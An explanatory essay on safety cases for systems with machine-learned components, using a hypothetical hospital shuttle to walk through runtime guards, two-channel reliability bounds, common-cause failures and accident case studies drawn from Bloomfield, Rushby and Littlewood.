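Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a threshold. They argue that AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures, so regulators should judge it like other safety-critical technology. Comparing deaths is still meaningful, since a pedestrian hit by a tired driver is no better off than one hit by an automated car. But because AI fails differently, it can cause fewer deaths overall while putting particular people at much higher risk.

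The detector misses 5 in 100 wheelchair users, who make up 1 per cent of encounters on the campus. Suppose the hospital's bus drivers miss 10 in 10,000 people, and the rate is the same for wheelchair users as for everyone else.

| Misses per 10,000 encounters | Bus driver | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| With wheelchair users | 10 | 500 |
| With everyone else | 10 | 0.5 |
| With the whole campus population | 10 | 5.5 |

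The detector misses slightly more than half as many people as the drivers do, so by the comparative argument the hospital should install it. But it would make the campus 50 times more dangerous for wheelchair users in order to make it 20 times safer for everyone else. In Starr's terms, the campus average measures neither individual risk, the chance that a given person dies in a year, nor societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people.

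Drivers also make most of their mistakes independently of one another. If 1,000 hospitals ran the same network, an update that made it worse in heavy rain would affect all of them at once. Its average performance over a dry summer would not reveal the problem. Someone who understood why the network detects people might have predicted it, so an explanation is valuable mainly because it can show when past performance no longer predicts future performance.

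Beating the average driver also does not show that the detector is better than the hospital's real options, which are a trained bus driver, a driver who uses the detector as an aid, or a walking-pace shuttle that stops for everything. The average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone.

These answers show that a safer average is not sufficient, but they do not justify the strict rule, because a learned component could satisfy all of them. The hospital could set a maximum miss rate for each group, introduce each update at a few sites first, and compare the detector with the best alternative it has, all without anyone explaining the network's weights. It would still worry about kinds of pedestrian it had not listed.

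The answers fit better with the weaker rule in IEC 61508, which lets developers use a technique that is "not recommended" if they can justify it to an assessor. The shuttle's developers would then have to explain why the hospital needs a learned detector when a laser scanner would be enough at walking pace. They would have to argue that saving 21 minutes on each trip is worth the extra risk, and the wheelchair users should have a say in that.

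## Guarding a learned component instead of trusting it

The hospital could satisfy a strict bar on learned components and still keep its detector if something else were responsible for preventing collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using a guard for this, which checks the learned component at run time. The safety case then has to justify trust in the guard, which may be much easier to understand than the detector.

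### Two perspectives and the range between them

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on assuring a system that contains machine learning. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal restrictions and automated examination. Under the dependability perspective, they expect the component to fail sometimes and surround it with simpler components that engineers can understand. Engineers used much the same methods years ago for bought-in software of uncertain origin.

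Most designs lie somewhere between the two, depending on how much credit the safety case takes for the learned component. Suppose the hospital wants the shuttle to miss at most one pedestrian in a million. If the safety case takes no credit for the detector, the guard has to meet the whole target, because the detector is assumed to be capable of missing everybody. With full credit, the detector has to meet the target alone. In between, the developers might claim only that the detector misses at most one person in 100, which 300 encounters without a miss would support, and rely on the guard for the remaining factor of 10,000. This division works only if the two figures can be multiplied, and often they can't be.

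Bloomfield and Rushby focus on safety cases that place little or no trust in the learned component, and they invite others to explore cases that trust it more. They think the reliability model by Dong and colleagues meets many of their conditions for a sound case, but they would still want run-time checks because much of its evidence is statistical.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that as AI makes up more of a system, developers wrongly turn from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", trying to make the AI itself safe. A self-driving car contains plenty of ordinary engineering that can check the AI from outside. An assistant built on a language model may be little more than a wrapper around the model, so its developers tend to put the protections inside the model too. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to judge the deployed system rather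 than the model, and to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses. The two-page paper does not compare systems built in the two ways, so its case rests on experience with conventional engineering.

### How a guard moves the burden of proof

One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that AI controls, and that is safe as long as it stays inside a specified block of airspace. Engineers could guard it in four steps:

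1. They state what must never happen, which is that the aircraft leaves the block.
2. They choose measurements that show when this is about to happen. An ordinary navigation system supplies the aircraft's position.
3. They write a conventional program that compares the position with the boundary, and hands control to a conventional guidance system when the aircraft comes too close.
4. They isolate this program so that the learned controller cannot disable or bypass it.

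The safety case now rests on the claims that the aircraft is safe inside the block, that the guard detects every approach to the boundary in time, and that the guidance system turns the aircraft back. None of these claims depends on how the learned controller makes decisions. A very bad controller would make the aircraft useless, because the guidance system would keep turning it back, but the aircraft would stay inside the block.

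Guards suit tasks where a result is hard to construct but easier to check. The check may need only a few measurements. A reactor's protection system, for example, monitors some temperatures, pressures and flows without modelling the core in detail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that aviation guidelines already allow a system needing the highest level of assurance, Level A, to consist of a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor.

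### Pairing a complex channel with a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much a simple second channel adds to reliability. They started from the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody claimed it was fault-free, and its required probability of failure on demand was 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe that its design contains no faults.

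Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it has some fault that could cause a critical failure. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

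The multiplication is valid because whether B is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that B has a fault somewhere does not make A more or less likely to fail on a given demand. With two ordinary fallible channels, a failure of A suggests that the demand is difficult, which makes a failure of B more likely too.

Suppose the shuttle's detector misses one person in 10,000, and the hospital is 99 per cent sure that the guard has no fault that could make it miss anyone. The shuttle then misses at most one person in a million on average. If the share of wheelchair users raises the detector's miss rate to 5.5 in 10,000, the bound rises to 5.5 in a million. The guard therefore also protects against unnoticed mistakes in the test data.

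This average covers two very different cases. There is a 99 per cent chance that the shuttle never misses anyone. Otherwise, the hospital may in effect be running an unguarded detector without knowing it.

Assessors must also allow for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system should do. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

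With plausible values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of it comes from C, which improving either channel would not reduce. They took the value for C from the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes, and they admit that nobody has experience estimating p_B.

An assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be linked. If A fails during testing, the assessor may wonder whether the engineers understood the requirements, and so trust B less. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. A simple rule from related work is to multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. Someone 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system fails less than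 once in 100 million demands.

### When the detector and the guard fail together

Many guards cannot plausibly be called perfect. Suppose the shuttle's guard misses one person in 1,000. If the guard and the detector fail independently, both miss the same person only once in 10 million encounters. But if the guard also misses a tenth of the people the detector misses, the result is very different:

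| In 10 million encounters | Independent failures | Guard misses a tenth of the detector's misses |
|---|---|---|
| People the detector misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People the guard misses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People both miss | 1 | 100 |
| Combined miss rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The guard misses one person in 1,000 in both columns, so testing it alone would not show which column applies. Even in the worse case, the guard cuts the shuttle's miss rate to a tenth of the detector's. But in that case, developers who multiplied the guard's miss rate by the detector's would underestimate the shuttle's miss rate by a factor of 100.

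To show with 95 per cent confidence that the guard misses at most a tenth of the people the detector misses, the developers would need about 30 people the detector misses, and the guard would have to detect all of them. If the detector misses one person in 10,000 encounters, finding those 30 would take 300,000 encounters, or about four years at 200 a day. Showing that the detector and guard together miss at most one person in a million would take 3 million encounters, the same number needed to show this for a single detector. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that no feasible test can validate independence, although tests can give modest confidence in it.

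Developers can speed this up by staging encounters they know are hard for the detector. It misses one wheelchair user in 20, so 600 such encounters, which would take three days on the track, would produce about 30 misses. If the guard detected the person in all 30 cases, that would be good evidence about wheelchair users but weak evidence about people the detector misses for other reasons.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) examines a system with two perception channels that looks for obstacles ahead of driverless freight trains. It tries to establish that the channels are independent by identifying the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision. If the two sets of pixels are statistically independent, the paper concludes that missed obstacles are independent too, and multiplies the miss rates. The calculation leaves out shared problems that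 at least one channel can be expected to recognise and report. This check is more informative than comparing miss rates because it could reveal that both channels depend on the same part of the image. But two networks can use different pixels and still both fail on an obstacle unlike anything in their training data.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe such a case from San Francisco. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person under the wheels of a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included this.

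### The guard also has to see

A self-driving vehicle has a perception system, which detects the objects around it, and an action system, which uses those detections to decide how to move. Guarding the action system is fairly easy, because a conventional program can use ordinary physics to check whether the vehicle would stop before reaching each person detected. But if the perception system misses a wheelchair user, the program will not check the distance to her and may approve a speed that kills her.

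The guard therefore needs its own view of the road, which Bloomfield and Rushby concede is hard to provide without machine learning. They call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no machine learning for perception or action, and "unassuredly guarded" if the guard depends on it. The aircraft in its block of airspace is assuredly guarded, while most designs for self-driving cars are unassuredly guarded.

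Conventional sensing is possible but crude. At 20 km/h, a laser scanner that triggered gentle braking for any object ahead would also stop the shuttle for hedges and bins. Braking at 5 metres per second squared would cut the stopping distance from nearly 8 metres to about 3, plus a metre or so travelled before the brakes act. The shuttle would then stop less often, but the harder braking would throw standing passengers to the floor.

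Emergency braking also covers only some of the dangers on ordinary roads. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an American classification of crashes into 37 categories, and tests in which cars' automatic braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. One reply is that a last-second guard need not understand the situation, because the only emergency responses are braking and swerving, however the danger arises. Engineers would still have to show that the guard always chooses the right response.

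Better perception would avoid much of this crudeness, but it can fail in complicated ways. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the system changed its classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never established where she was heading. Uber's way of combining sensor data was particularly poor. Newer methods are better, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure them.

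### Partial remedies

#### Diversity and layers

A nuclear plant has an operational control system that runs it and a limitation system that intervenes to keep it within safe limits while it continues to operate. The shutdown system acts only if both fail to keep the plant within those limits, and the safety case depends on the shutdown system.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for vehicles. The main system and a separate safety system both use machine learning, ideally with different sensors or training data, and a conventional emergency guard backs them up. For example, the main system might classify an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. The safety system could treat the box as an obstruction earlier and change lanes, so the guard would not have to brake.

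The safety case then claims only that the middle layer makes emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, which is much easier to test than a claim about missed pedestrians. If the hospital accepts one hard stop a day, a few weeks of driving will show whether the shuttle stays within that limit.

The benefit depends on the layers having separate views of the road. Some published safety systems, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, check the vehicle's actions against the same model of the scene that the main system uses, so they cannot protect a pedestrian missing from that model.

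#### Checkable outputs and explanations

Some AI outputs can be checked without knowing how the AI produced them. A conventional tool can verify that a timetable has no clashes, or that a program meets its formal specification. Explanations can also make an output easier to check. If a system refuses a loan and its explanation is that an income $5,000 higher would have led to approval, a program can test this against the bank's policy. However, such explanations can be manipulated, and a checking tool may not cover an unusual design. For example, an aerodynamic simulator might not handle an asymmetric aircraft.

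A detector's output is harder to check, because a report that nobody is there comes with no evidence to verify. The shuttle's developers could require the network to back up that report with laser readings showing bare road throughout the lane, which a conventional program could check. But the shuttle would then stop for a plastic bag as readily as for a child, as it would with the laser scanner.

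#### Micro operational design domains

Bloomfield and Rushby's third remedy is to use several conventional guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions, which they call a micro operational design domain. In slow traffic, forward-looking radar with emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, a guard could use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce speed instead of braking hard. Another component has to recognise the current conditions and select the guard, and it must also be assured. They think this task is simple enough that it might not need machine learning.

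This could work well for the shuttle. Suppose 2.5 kilometres of its 3-kilometre route ran between fences, where nothing should be in the lane. The guard could let the shuttle travel at 20 km/h there and stop it for any object within 10 metres. On the remaining 500 metres, around the clinic entrance, the guard could limit the shuttle to 6 km/h and stop it for anything within two metres. It would use roadside markers to determine which rule to apply. The trip would take 12.5 minutes, compared with nine at 20 km/h throughout and 30 at 6 km/h. The learned detector could still slow the shuttle smoothly before the guard had to brake, but the safety case would not depend on it.

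The hospital can do this because it controls the route. On public roads, nobody can fence off most of the journey.

### Which objections the guard answers

With a conventional guard, engineers can understand the component that performs the safety function, which answers premise 3 of the general objection. Premise 2 then becomes much weaker, because developers can combine a feasible amount of testing with a justified belief that the guard has no faults. If the guard uses machine learning to perceive the road, both premises apply again. The guard is still a second channel, but the developers cannot show how independent it is of the first.

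Premise 4, about test data and operating conditions, becomes easier to deal with but still applies. The developers no longer need to know how often wheelchair users cross the road, but they do need to know whether the scanner detects a black coat in heavy rain, which technicians can measure directly. They also need to know how often harmless objects enter the lane, because a guard that stops the shuttle every few minutes will tempt the staff to switch it off.

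A guard does not address premise 5. A team that assumes its system is safe can overlook hazards when writing the guard's requirements, just as it can when writing the detector's, and the guard does not protect against hazards missing from its requirements.

On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor worked as specified and still made an emergency worse. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft had stalled and was in fact rolling that fast, so the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong measure for the link between what a monitor measures and the danger it is meant to detect. That link may hold on one demand and fail on the next, so engineers have to estimate how often it holds. In the shuttle's scanner, the program that compares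 distances could be perfect, but the detection of pedestrians could only be reliable. The simple product bound therefore does not cover the whole guard.

### When no safe state exists

A guard needs something safe to do when it intervenes. A reactor can shut down and a train can stop. The shuttle can usually stop safely too, but not in front of the emergency department, where it would block ambulances. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews.

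An aircraft in flight cannot stop when a monitor raises an alarm, so another system has to take over, and engineers must assure that system as well. False alarms also become dangerous, as they were in 1997. In Littlewood and Rushby's analysis, the rate of false alarms depends entirely on the monitor and the equipment it shares with the main channel, because a good main channel cannot prevent them. If a false alarm could be catastrophic, they suggest that the chance of a fault that causes one might have to be as low as one in a million. Extensive testing without a false alarm could relax this requirement to about one in 1,000.

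Designers trying to avoid false alarms may disable the guard when it is needed. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate component monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. The designers probably added this condition to prevent false warnings, Littlewood and Rushby think. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

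A car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway needs about nine seconds and 130 metres to stop with moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared. Until it stops, the fallback has to keep it in its lane and away from other vehicles, so the fallback needs perception too. A conventional fallback might manage this on a clearly marked road, but the developers would have to show that it also works at roadworks, where the learned system is most likely to need help.

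General-purpose assistants are harder to guard because nobody can specify in advance which outputs are correct. Bloomfield and Rushby note that these systems can also do harm while working as intended, for example by helping someone plan an attack. Besides guards, they would rely on society's ability to detect harm early and recover from it, but they warn that recovery cannot be the main strategy where the harm would be irreversible.
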